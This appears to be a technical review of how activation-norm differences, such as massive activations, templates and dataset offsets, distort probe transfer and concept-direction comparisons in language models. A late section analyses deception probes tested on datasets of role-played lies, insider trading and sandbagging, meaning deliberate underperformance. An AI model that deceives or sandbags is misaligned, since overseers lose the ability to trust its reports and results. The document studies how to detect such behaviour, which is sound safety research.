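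Massive activations may not require a gated MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with a purely linear MLP and models with only attention layers. Both kinds still developed activation values above 600, though these values built up gradually over several layers.

Mao and colleagues also tested how the trigger affects attention. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Overwriting its trigger coordinate with a value of −7.5 or lower removed the massive activations and cut this share to about 46%. Some of that 46% may not reflect an attention sink. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first, so even attention would still give the first token an average of 29% in a ten-token sentence.

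### A change of template can move the outlier

Many models are meant to be run with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text, and many chat templates add markers and newlines. Either can change which token has the massive activations.

Owen and colleagues ran 18 models with and without the BOS token, and 14 had massive activations in both conditions. Almost any first token can develop them, so leaving out the BOS token usually moves them to the first word. A raw sentence may then have its outlier on "The", while the same sentence in a chat has it on the marker that opens the turn.

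Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had massive activations only with the BOS token, and in Gemma 3 the values were much smaller without it. Removing the token also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8 to 57 for Gemma 2 2B and from 6 to 123 for Gemma 2 9B, while Llama 2 7B stayed at 5.1. If a probe fails to transfer between Gemma activations with and without the BOS token, the cause may therefore be a real breakdown in the model's processing as well as a difference in norm.

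A template can also put text before the BOS token or insert a second BOS token later. In the Llama and Qwen models, position matters far more than token identity, so if the BOS token is displaced, the massive activations would probably appear on whichever token now comes first. In the older Gemma models, identity clearly matters, and the outlier might move with the BOS token. Printing the norm of every token in one prompt shows which tokens have the massive activations in a given model.

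Delimiters also cause a problem, because researchers often read a statement's activation at its final full stop. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline in the text carries massive activations. When the prompt is only the statement, that token is the statement's final full stop. If a chat template puts a newline before the statement, the newline carries the massive activations instead, and the full stop is an ordinary token. The activations read in the two contexts would then have very different norms even if the model represented the statement identically.

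The location of massive activations varies between models. In Llama 2 13B they occur only at the first token, whereas in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". Owen and colleagues found them on content words, including "cold" and "polished", in Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models. A fixed list of suspicious tokens will therefore miss some massive activations.

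### Models without massive activations

OLMo 2 7B was the only one of the 18 models with no massive activations in either condition. It normalizes the output of each sublayer, and the extra output norm in the training experiments above also reduced the largest values. But output normalization can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 uses it too and still has massive activations when the BOS token is present.

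Researchers have also removed massive activations by changing the model's design. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 a learned key and value that belonged to no token, and the massive activations disappeared. Owen and colleagues reproduced this in GPT-2, but the same change failed in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, where the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Combining the change with a method that limits the variance of the weights lowered the maximum to 158, with a median of 0.7.

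That combination no longer meets the definition, since 158 is only about 226 times the median. But by the Gaussian estimate, a token with this value would have about 3.5 times the norm of its neighbours. So a model without massive activations can still have large norm differences between tokens.

### Averaging over tokens

Some studies represent a text by the mean of its token activations. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which 99 have norm 1 and the sink token has norm 100, about the ratio that the Gaussian estimate gives for Llama 2 7B. The sink token then contributes 100 of the 199 in the sum of the norms, or about half.

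The sink token's influence on the direction of the mean is usually larger than half, because the other 99 activations partly cancel one another. Suppose the 99 text tokens are all perpendicular to the sink token. If they are also perpendicular to one another, their sum has length √99 ≈ 10, and the cosine between the mean and the sink token is 0.995. If all 99 instead point the same way, the cosine is still 0.71.

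Two unrelated texts can then look similar purely because of their sink tokens. If the sink tokens are identical and the text parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the two means ranges from about 0.5, when the tokens within each text all point the same way, to 0.99, when they are all perpendicular to each other.

The sink token's effect also depends on the length of the text, because it adds a vector of length 100/n to the mean of n tokens. That vector has length 10 for a bare statement of 10 tokens and 1 for a chat prompt of 100 tokens, while the text part has length at most 1. A large offset therefore separates the means of the two contexts even if the model represents the statement identically in both.

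Such an offset can also distort a concept direction within a single context. If the true statements have 10 tokens and the false ones have 11, the sink token contributes 10 to one class mean and about 9.1 to the other. The mean-difference direction then contains a component of length 0.9 that reflects only token count and may well be larger than the component for truth. Leaving the sink token out of the average, or dividing each activation by its norm before averaging, would largely prevent this.

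## Norm differences between token positions, prompt formats and datasets

Leaving out the sink token removes the largest norm in a prompt, but the other tokens also differ in norm. How much they differ depends on the positions an analyst reads, the prompt format and the source of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva made the most systematic measurements, recording activation norms in seven models on ten text corpora, including news articles, scientific papers, stories, questions, online comments and computer code.

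### Spread within a corpus

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the spread of norms with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing by the mean makes the spread comparable between models with small and large activation norms. If the norms are roughly Gaussian, a CV of 8% means about 95% of them lie within 16% of the mean.

They read the residual stream three quarters of the way through each model, for example at layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the CV separately for the last token of each prompt, for all prompt tokens pooled, and for the tokens the model generated in reply. The table gives averages over the ten corpora.

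| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |

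Activation norms at the last prompt token vary little in the Llama and Qwen models, with coefficients of variation from 4.5% to 14.6% across all ten corpora. The spread also depends on the layer, and in every model it was smallest after the last block.

Pooling all prompt tokens raises the CV of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8% to 140%, mainly because the pool includes the first token, which carries massive activations. A small calculation shows how few such tokens it takes. If a fraction p of the tokens have k times the norm of all the others, then

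CV = (k − 1)√(p(1 − p)) / (1 + p(k − 1))

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the first token has about 14 times the norm of later tokens in both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, so 14 is a realistic value for k. With one such token per 100, the formula gives a CV of 114%, even though the other 99 norms are identical. With one per 1,000, it gives 41%. A pooled CV therefore depends on prompt length as well as on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva saw this dilution of the first token's effect when they added later positions to the pool one by one.

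For a given k, the formula gives at most (k − 1)/(2√k) at any prompt length, which is 174% for k = 14. If first tokens alone account for the 479% in Qwen2.5-7B, their norm must be at least 94 times that of the other tokens. So the factor of 14 does not apply to every model.

The gap between first and later tokens also changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's norm was 20 at layer 0, about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, and 248 at layer 27, the last layer. These norms were the same in all eight prompts because each began with the same BOS token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where the norm at the first position was more than ten times that at other positions, except in the early layers and the last one. Including the first token may therefore have little effect at an early layer and a very large one a few layers later.

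Norms vary less across generated tokens than across pooled prompt tokens. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the average norm of generated tokens hardly changes from one position to the next at a given layer. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, with a CV of 90%. Aparin and Gaintseva link this to unconstrained generation but do not test the link. By the formula above, the CV would be this high if one generated token in a hundred had 11 times the usual norm. It therefore makes sense to check for such tokens before comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version on generated text.

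### The exception of Gemma

Gemma-2-9B-it has a CV of 52.7% at the last prompt token, at least about six times the Llama and Qwen values. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this is largely due to the model's extra normalization of sublayer outputs. This is a hypothesis, because they tested only one Gemma model, which also differs from the Llama and Qwen models in its training and other parts of its design.

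The results by corpus suggest that the architecture can't be the whole explanation. The CV in Gemma was 17% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and 21% on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It was between 47% and 62% on six other corpora, 82% on online comments and 88% on scientific papers. Something about the texts or their final tokens must also matter, though it seems to affect Llama less. The news articles had the second-lowest CV in Gemma but the highest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

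Experiments on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, suggest the same. Gahtan and colleagues investigated why its first token distorted their comparison of layers. Removing the output normalization made the residual stream collapse, so they could not isolate that normalization's effect. Removing the normalization of queries and keys inside attention made the distortion worse. But models with untrained weights, or with only a short pretraining, did not show the distortion. They concluded that the normalization layers modulate an effect found in trained models but do not fully explain it. Their experiments concern the first token, though, and the spread at the last token could have another cause.

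Gemma's CV could come from a few outliers or from a broad spread of norms. If 2% of the prompts ended in a token with five times the usual norm and all the others had identical norms, the CV would be 52%, but most pairs of prompts would be as comparable as in Llama. If the norms are spread out broadly, most pairs would differ. A histogram of the norms would distinguish these cases, and measuring OLMo 2, which also normalizes sublayer outputs, would help test the architectural hypothesis.

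### Differences between datasets

None of these figures shows whether activations are longer in one corpus than in another. Suppose the norms in one corpus have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, and those in another have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8 (made-up numbers). Both corpora have a CV of 8%, although the mean norm is twice as large in the second. The averages in the table don't show such a difference either. The 8.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, is the mean of ten CVs, each computed within one corpus.

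Few papers report mean norms by dataset, but one experiment on tool use suggests that the differences can be large. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. They read the activation just before the model starts to reason, and computed the mean-difference direction v between prompts where the model called a tool and prompts where it did not. They then added v, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the activations in order to change the decision:

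h′ = h + αv

On the When2Call benchmark, they used coefficients of 4, 8 and 12 for both of their models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On BFCL, a second benchmark, they kept these values for Qwen but raised them to 10, 20 and 30 for GLM, because its mean activation norm was much greater there than in any other setting. GLM's activations came from the same kind of token position on both benchmarks, so the prompts must have caused much of the difference in norm.

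Multiplying all activations by a common factor would not require larger coefficients, because v would grow by the same factor. With made-up numbers again, if the activation norm is 100 and v has length 5, α = 4 adds a vector 20% as long as the activation. If every activation becomes 2.5 times as long, so does v, and the share is still 20%. But if the extra length comes from an offset that all BFCL prompts share, the norm rises to 250 while v keeps its length of 5. The share then falls to 8%, and restoring it to 20% takes α = 10. If GLM did need larger coefficients on BFCL, its activations there probably contained a large component unrelated to the decision.

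The results leave some doubt about whether that is needed. At the smallest coefficient, adding v made GLM call a tool in 29% of the BFCL prompts where it otherwise would not have, compared with 3% on When2Call. At the largest coefficient, the figures were 79% and 21%. Either the larger coefficients more than compensated for the norm, or decisions on BFCL are easier to change.

A difference in norm between datasets is a particular problem when the datasets are the two classes a probe must distinguish. *Fresh in memory* (2025) examines whether a probe can tell which of two datasets a model saw more recently in training. Such a probe could succeed just by detecting which activations have larger norms. To rule this out, the researchers also trained probes on subsets in which both datasets had the same distribution of norms and other activation statistics. They balanced these statistics jointly,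 so that examples with both a high norm and a high kurtosis (a measure of how far a few coordinates stand out), for instance, were equally common in both datasets. Joint balancing is demanding because six statistics with five bins each give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, and only those that contain examples from both datasets can be balanced.

### Differences between prompt formats

A chat template surrounds the user's text with control tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. The last token of a formatted prompt is therefore usually a control token, whereas a bare statement ends in a word or a full stop, so comparing last tokens across the two formats means comparing different kinds of token. The small CVs for last prompt tokens don't rule out a difference in mean norm between formats, because they measure spread around a mean, and a change of format can move the mean.

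Control tokens and content tokens also differ in how their activations vary from prompt to prompt. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes of the activations, then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio is 1 when all the variance lies along one axis, and d when it is equal along all d axes. On 240 texts, the ratio in Llama-3.1-8B was 10.3 at the control token before the reply and 97.3 at the last content token. The corresponding values were 8.6 and 42.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 14.7 and 62.8 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a difference in overall norm can't explain the gap. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the lower ratio at the control token as a narrow channel that determines whether the model refuses.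 Part of the gap may arise simply because the control token is the same in every prompt, while the last content token varies.

The outlier coordinates can also differ between content and control tokens. In one set of content activations from Llama-3.1-8B, coordinate 788 accounted for 32% of the variance, while at the control token no coordinate accounted for more than 5%. Dividing each activation by its norm would not undo this change in the relative scale of individual coordinates.

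Even content positions differ from one another. If one coordinate holds 32% of the variance, the participation ratio can be at most 1/0.32², or about 9.8. The ratio at Llama's last content token was ten times higher, so the outlier coordinate must have held a smaller share of the variance there. The 32% figure must come from other positions or other texts.

The most direct test of a format effect would be to put the same content into several templates and compare the mean norms at each layer. Such measurements are scarce. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) comes close, with the same texts under different prompts in models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It reports the relative change

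‖X_B − X_A‖² / ‖X_A‖²,

where X_A and X_B contain the activations of all the texts under prompts A and B, and the squared length is the sum of all squared entries. The change grew with depth. It was smallest when both prompts asked about the same attribute at the same level of detail, and largest when one of them was irrelevant to the text. But this measure combines length and direction. It equals 1 if every activation doubles in length, and also if every activation turns by 60° and keeps its length.

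*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used seven types of prompt to compute steering vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This shows that prompt format affects a concept's direction, but comparing directions doesn't show whether format also affects activation norms.

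### What to expect in a comparison

In Llama and Qwen models, the norms of last tokens usually differ only modestly between prompts with the same format and dataset. With a CV of 8%, and if the norms are roughly Gaussian, the norms for two random prompts differ by less than 20% of the mean about nine times out of ten. A new template or dataset can add a shift of unknown size, and the GLM case suggests that this shift can reach a factor of two or more. Norms can differ much more between token positions, by a factor of about 14 to perhaps 100 when one of the tokens is the first. Averages that include the first token retain part of this difference, but less of it as the text gets longer.

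Reporting the mean and the median norm in each context takes little effort and reveals most of these cases. If the medians differ, typical tokens have different norms. If only the means differ, a few extreme tokens probably cause the difference.

Matching the norms of two positions does not make them equivalent, however. When Gahtan and colleagues divided each token's activation by its norm in Qwen3.5, their conclusion about the model's layers stayed the same. Reading a single position instead of averaging over the passage could still shift the measurement substantially.

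## How scale and offset differences change probe transfer

A difference in norm between two contexts hurts probe transfer in some cases but not others, depending on whether the difference is the same for every example and whether the analyst measures accuracy or AUROC. It can even make a probe appear to transfer when only the activation norms carry over.

### From activations to scores

A probe predicts the concept when its score w·h exceeds its threshold t. (Many programs store the threshold as an intercept of −t and check whether w·h − t is positive.) If the four kinds of difference described earlier turn h into h′ = c·s·Dh + b in the target context, the frozen probe gives the score

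w·h′ = c·s·(w·Dh) + w·b

A common factor c alone multiplies every score by c, and an offset b alone adds w·b. Both keep the scores in the same order, so AUROC is the same in the target as in the source. Accuracy can change a lot because the threshold doesn't move with the scores.

In the made-up case below, positive examples have a mean score of 6 in the source context and negative examples have a mean of 4. The two classes are the same size, scores within each class are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 5.

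| Change in the target context | Positive scores | Negative scores | Accuracy at threshold 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Every activation doubled | 12 | 8 | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Offset that adds 2 to every score | 8 | 6 | 51.1% | 0.998 |
| Half of each class doubled | 6 or 12 | 4 or 8 | 73.9% | 0.758 |
| Only the negatives doubled | 6 | 8 | 48.9% | 0.037 |

In the source, the threshold lies two standard deviations from each class mean, so the accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. Doubling every activation moves the negative class mean to 8 and its standard deviation to 1. That mean is now three standard deviations above the threshold, so the probe labels almost everything positive. A threshold of 10 would restore the original accuracy.

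Much smaller scale factors also reduce accuracy. If the target activations are 25% longer, the average negative example falls exactly on the threshold and accuracy drops to 75%. Activation norms in GPT-2 XL grow by 4.5% per layer, so applying a probe ten layers later would lower accuracy to 53% even if the model represented the concept identically at both layers.

A common factor doesn't change a probe's predictions if the threshold is 0, because doubling a score doesn't change its sign. Subtracting the source mean μ from both source and target activations doesn't give the probe this protection, because checking whether w·(h′ − μ) exceeds 0 is the same as checking whether w·h′ exceeds w·μ, which is still 5 here.

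Only the component of an offset along w shifts the probe's scores, but two unrelated directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the absolute value of their cosine averages about 0.012. If w has length 1, an offset of length 100 unrelated to the concept would typically shift the scores by about 1.2, which lowers accuracy in the example to about 65%.

These cases follow from one formula. Let g be the gap between the average scores of the two classes in the target, σ their standard deviation, and m the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the classes. Then

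accuracy = ½ [Φ((g/2 + m)/σ) + Φ((g/2 − m)/σ)]

This is equivalent to Yang and colleagues' error formula when m is 0, as it is after the centring they assume. Without that centring, accuracy can be poor because g is small, which means the direction no longer separates the classes, or because m is large, which means only that the threshold is in the wrong place.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe transfers poorly because the direction changed or because an offset shifted the scores. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes to predict the right answer to yes/no questions about cause and effect. The probes were at least 95% accurate within each of five question templates, but probes trained on one template averaged 67.2% on the others. Ding and Zhang conclude that the direction depends on the template. In the worked example, shifting the scores by 60% of the gap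 between the classes also lowers accuracy to 67%, with the direction unchanged.

The same ambiguity affects their transfer to a second benchmark, where accuracy was 84% to 91% at layer 24 but only 51% to 61% at layer 16. The high accuracy at layer 24 shows that both the direction and the threshold transferred. The low accuracy at layer 16 could result from a lost direction or a shifted threshold, and AUROC would show which.

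### Factors that vary by example

AUROC can fall when scale varies between examples. In the fourth row of the table, half of the activations in each class are twice as long as before, so the positives score 6 or 12 and the negatives 4 or 8. Without noise, a random positive outranks a random negative in three of the four equally likely pairings, all except 6 against 8. AUROC is therefore 0.75, or 0.758 with noise, even though every activation points in the same direction u as in the source.

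A negative example outscores a positive one when its scale factor is more than 1.5 times as large, because the classes score 4 and 6 before scaling and 6/4 = 1.5. This threshold depends on how far the scores are from zero. If the classes scored −1 and 1, the gap between them would be the same, but no positive factors could make a negative example outscore a positive one. The ranking errors come from the 5 points that both classes share, because each example's factor multiplies those points along with the part that differs.

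The spreads that Aparin and Gaintseva measured give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the lengths in the target vary independently of the class and add to the existing noise. With the coefficient of variation of 8% that they found at the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC in the example would fall only from 0.998 to about 0.986. With the 53% they found in Gemma-2-9B-it, it would fall to about 0.70. (Both figures treat the resulting scores as Gaussian, which is a rough approximation for Gemma.)

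### Factors that vary by coordinate

If each coordinate has its own scale factor, the score becomes w·Dh = (Dw)·h, where D is the diagonal matrix of those factors. Applying the old probe to the rescaled activations is therefore the same as applying a probe with weights Dw to the original activations. These weights usually separate the classes less well than w, and in some cases they rank them backwards.

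Suppose the class means in the source context differ by (1, 1) and a probe trained there has weights (2, −1). The negative weight can help when the two coordinates share noise, because subtracting one from the other cancels some of it. In the source, positives score higher than negatives by an average of 2 − 1 = 1. If the second coordinate is three times larger in the target, the class means differ by (1, 3) and the average score difference becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so positives score lower than negatives.

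The rescaling can't reverse the ranking of a probe whose weights are the mean-difference direction. Its gap in the target is the sum of the squared coordinates of δ, each multiplied by a positive factor, so it can't be negative. With Gaussian scores, AUROC would stay above 0.5, although the rescaling could still amplify noisy coordinates and bring it close to chance. Whether rescaling can explain a reversed ranking therefore depends on the type of concept direction.

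### Transfer on length alone

Norm differences can also make transfer look too good. Suppose that in both contexts, positive examples happen to have longer activations than negative ones. In made-up numbers with three coordinates:

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (12, 1, 0) | (12, 0, 1) |
| Negative | (8, −1, 0) | (8, 0, −1) |

The first coordinate accounts for most of the length and represents a direction that all examples share. The concept is in the second coordinate in context A and in the third in context B. The mean-difference direction in A is (4, 2, 0). In B, the positives score 48 and the negatives 32 along this direction, so the transfer is perfect. Without the first coordinate, all scores in B would be 0.

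A probe retrained in B would also classify perfectly, so comparing the transferred probe with it would not reveal the problem. Scoring examples by the norm r alone helps detect it. If r separates the classes in the same direction in both contexts, some of the transfer may come from the norm.

How often this happens is unclear, but norms carry some information about the classes in common datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) studied whether activations show that an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the norm at a single layer gave an AUROC of 0.51 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.62 in Mistral-7B. The best supervised classifiers reached 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89, respectively.

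The norms of several layers together are more informative than the norm of one layer. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used 12 numbers, such as the curvature of a fitted polynomial, to summarize how the norm changes from layer to layer. A classifier trained on these numbers distinguished factual from hallucinated responses with an average AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.952 for a probe on the full activation at the best layer. Both results come from training and testing within one dataset, so they don't show whether the norm signal transfers to another.

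Both teams also checked whether the probes could be relying on text length, which alone gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61. This doesn't rule out a role for the activation norm, because the norm at a final token can vary with the wording, the punctuation or the model's processing even when two texts have the same number of words.

### Pooling contexts before computing AUROC

When a test set combines examples from two contexts, AUROC also compares positives from one context with negatives from the other. Suppose half of the test set comes from the source context in the first table and half from a target context where every activation is twice as long. AUROC is 0.998 within each context but 0.758 in the combined set. This is the same value as when half of each class is doubled, because in both cases the scale varies from example to example.

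A large offset has a similar effect. If every score in context B is higher than every score in context A, and both contexts are balanced and equally large, then

pooled AUROC = ¼ (AUROC_A + AUROC_B) + ¼

The pooled value can't exceed 0.75, even if the probe is perfect in both contexts.

Pooling can also inflate AUROC if the contexts contain different shares of positive examples. Suppose A and B have the same number of examples, 10% of A's and 90% of B's are positive, and the probe is at chance within each context. If an offset raises all scores in B above those in A, most positives outrank most negatives because they come from B. The pooled AUROC is then 0.90. With an offset in the other direction, it would be 0.10. Computing AUROC separately in each context avoids both errors.

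### What a score below chance rules out

A positive common factor or a shared offset preserves the ranking, so neither can reduce a good AUROC to below chance. A factor that varies by example but is unrelated to the class can disrupt a ranking like the one in the first table, but this only moves the AUROC towards 0.5. A transferred AUROC of 0.2 therefore needs another explanation.

Some of the remaining explanations involve scale. In the last row of the first table, only the negative examples have larger norms than before, and AUROC falls to 0.037 even though every direction u is unchanged. Per-coordinate scale factors can also reverse a trained probe's ranking, and a test set can mix contexts with different offsets and different shares of positives. Otherwise, the model may represent the concept differently, or the probe may have learned something other than the concept.

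### Hallucination probes: weak transfer without an offset

Lee and colleagues tested transfer between TruthfulQA and two sets of conversations, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ready-made responses from each dataset, some factual and some hallucinated. The "mean shift" in their title is the mean-difference direction between factual and hallucinated responses within a dataset, not an offset between datasets.

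Within a dataset, removing this direction from the activations lowered detection to chance level (an AUROC of 0.499). But the directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines from 0.075 to 0.154. The directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine of about 0.85.

Transfer without any target examples was better where the cosine was higher, with a correlation of 0.86 over six transfers. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the three pairs of datasets provide only three distinct cosines. Lee and colleagues then adapted the Mistral probes with 500 labelled examples from the target dataset. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset. Their margin above chance was therefore less than half that of the target-trained probes, though Lee and colleagues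 describe the result as a rapid recovery.

A common factor or an offset can't explain this gap, since neither would have lowered AUROC. The 500 examples also seem to be enough to find a good direction, since a new probe that Cho and colleagues trained on 400 labelled TruthfulQA examples in Qwen2-7B reached 0.894. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that the source data may have limited the adapted probes' performance.

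Lee and colleagues attribute the low cosines to different types of hallucination, because the directions agree within TruthfulQA and disagree between datasets. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a style, which could also explain their high cosine. The scale of individual coordinates can affect a cosine too.

A smaller experiment held the questions constant. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe for ready-made TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.943. When Lee and colleagues applied the mean-difference direction from those answers to answers the model had generated, AUROC was 0.477, which is indistinguishable from chance with 817 examples. The mean-difference directions for the two kinds of answer had a cosine of −0.095. Neither the topic nor an offset can explain this failure. The errors a model makes by itself may differ from the errors that people wrote to test it.

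### A correctness probe that ranks answers backwards

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and found that transfer to other question-answering datasets could fall well below chance. On SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, which cover science, everyday knowledge and fact checking, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66 in eight models. On HaluEval, where each example contains a passage, a question and an answer, it was between 0.18 and 0.47 in six models. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 to 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is present in HaluEval but lies along a different direction.

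A perpendicular direction would give an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't explain 0.18 by itself. Under the same assumptions as the formula of Yang and colleagues, with equal spread in both classes,

AUROC ≈ Φ(‖δ‖ · cos / (√2 σ)),

where δ is the mean-difference direction in the target, cos is its cosine with the probe and σ is the standard deviation of the scores along a unit-length w. If the cosine is −0.08, an AUROC of 0.18 requires δ to be about 16 times as long as σ. That is possible if the activations vary little along the probe. In such a case even a slight negative alignment matters, and "nearly perpendicular" is a misleading description of how the probe behaves. The sign would be informative here, but the paper gives only the absolute value.

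Neither an offset shared by all HaluEval examples nor a common scale factor can be the cause, because neither changes AUROC. Differences in the scale of individual coordinates remain a possible cause, since they can reverse the ranking given by a trained probe like the one Cho and colleagues used. They standardized the activations, but with means and standard deviations computed on the training data, so a coordinate that varies three times as much in HaluEval as in TruthfulQA would still do so afterward.

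The success of the native refit also doesn't show whether scale differences caused the old probe to transfer poorly, because a new probe would learn weights that suit the new scales. Standardizing the HaluEval activations with their own mean and standard deviation and then reapplying the old probe would be more informative.

GPT-2's results also give reason to doubt that the HaluEval probes detect correctness. This 2019 model, with 124 million parameters, reached a native AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval, but only 0.732 on TruthfulQA and 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. A model that small is unlikely to know the right answers so much more often in HaluEval than in the other two datasets. The passage may supply the answer, or the hallucinated answers may differ from the correct ones in style or length. If a probe relies on such a surface feature, and the feature goes with correct answers in one dataset but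 wrong answers in another, the probe will rank wrong answers above correct ones in the second dataset.

The training method made a large difference on the other three datasets. In Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on all 3,584 coordinates had a transfer AUROC of 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA. When Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations to the five directions most related to correctness in TruthfulQA, the AUROCs rose to 0.64 and 0.61. The full probe probably gave weight to directions that helped slightly in TruthfulQA but added noise elsewhere.

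Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one helped more. The average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral-7B, but hardly changed in GPT-2. In the larger models, a single frozen probe can therefore rank answers well on an unseen dataset, so differences in scale between these datasets can't have been a serious obstacle. The averages exclude HaluEval, so this argument doesn't extend to the reversed ranking there.

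### Deception probes and the choice of tokens

Tests of deception probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters also produced reversed rankings. The tests used three datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: one of role-played dialogues, one about insider trading, and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses, and the smaller models only read them. Each probe took the average activation over all tokens of a response as input.

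The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, but 0.468 over 30 transfers between datasets. The five transfers from role-play to sandbagging, one per model, were consistently reversed, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 averaged about 0.52, so most of the failures were a loss of signal.

The role-play responses are free dialogue, whereas the sandbagging responses are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. A follow-up experiment on Llama-3.2-3B tested whether averaging over the whole response made the probe sensitive to this difference in format. It compared probes on the whole response with probes on the final four tokens, and also replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer.

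| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Final four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

For the original responses, changing the tokens moved AUROC from a clear reversal to slightly above chance, with the same model, layer, texts and labels. The fixed sentence raised AUROC for one choice of tokens and lowered it for the other. The reversal therefore can't be a general property of how this model represents deception. But each choice of tokens had its own probe, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the different probe weights. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had determined whether a response counted as deceptive.

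The follow-up scaled each averaged activation to length 1, so the norm of the average can't have caused the reversal directly. But it did this after averaging, so tokens with large norms still counted for more, and their share could differ between free dialogue and multiple-choice answers.

Pooling questions from two sources is another possible explanation. The 912 sandbagging responses answer questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Only 21 of the deceptive responses answer MMLU questions, and only 29 of the honest ones answer WMDP questions. A score based only on the question's source would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.946, or 0.054 with the sign reversed.

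The role-play probe would therefore produce a strong reversal if it scored WMDP questions lower than MMLU questions, regardless of what it detected about deception. That would be an offset between two contexts within one test set. The opposite effects of the fixed sentence did appear within each source, but those results are uncertain because the groups were small (21 and 29). They also concern only the change in AUROC, so they don't show whether the original reversal would hold within a single source.

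## How scale differences change the similarity of concept directions

Unlike probe transfer, the cosine between two concept directions needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the length of either vector. But it does depend on the relative scale of the coordinates. A single outlier coordinate can make unrelated directions look almost identical, or make directions that agree on every other coordinate look opposed.

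### The one factor that cosine ignores

Suppose every activation in context A becomes c times as long, where c is positive. Both class means grow by the same factor, and so does the mean-difference direction δ. Since cosine divides by length,

cos(c·δ_A, δ_B) = cos(δ_A, δ_B)

The growth of activation norms with depth doesn't by itself change the cosine between mean-difference directions from two layers. When all activations grow by a factor c, a probe trained without a penalty on its weights also keeps its direction, because dividing its weights by c gives the same scores.

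Many probes, however, are trained with a penalty on large weights, and such a probe can change direction. A formula from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows why:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much each coordinate varies among examples with the same label and how the coordinates vary together. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the penalty. As λ grows, the direction of w_λ approaches that of δ. Multiplying all activations by c multiplies δ by c and Σ by c², which changes the direction of w_λ in the same way as dividing λ by c².

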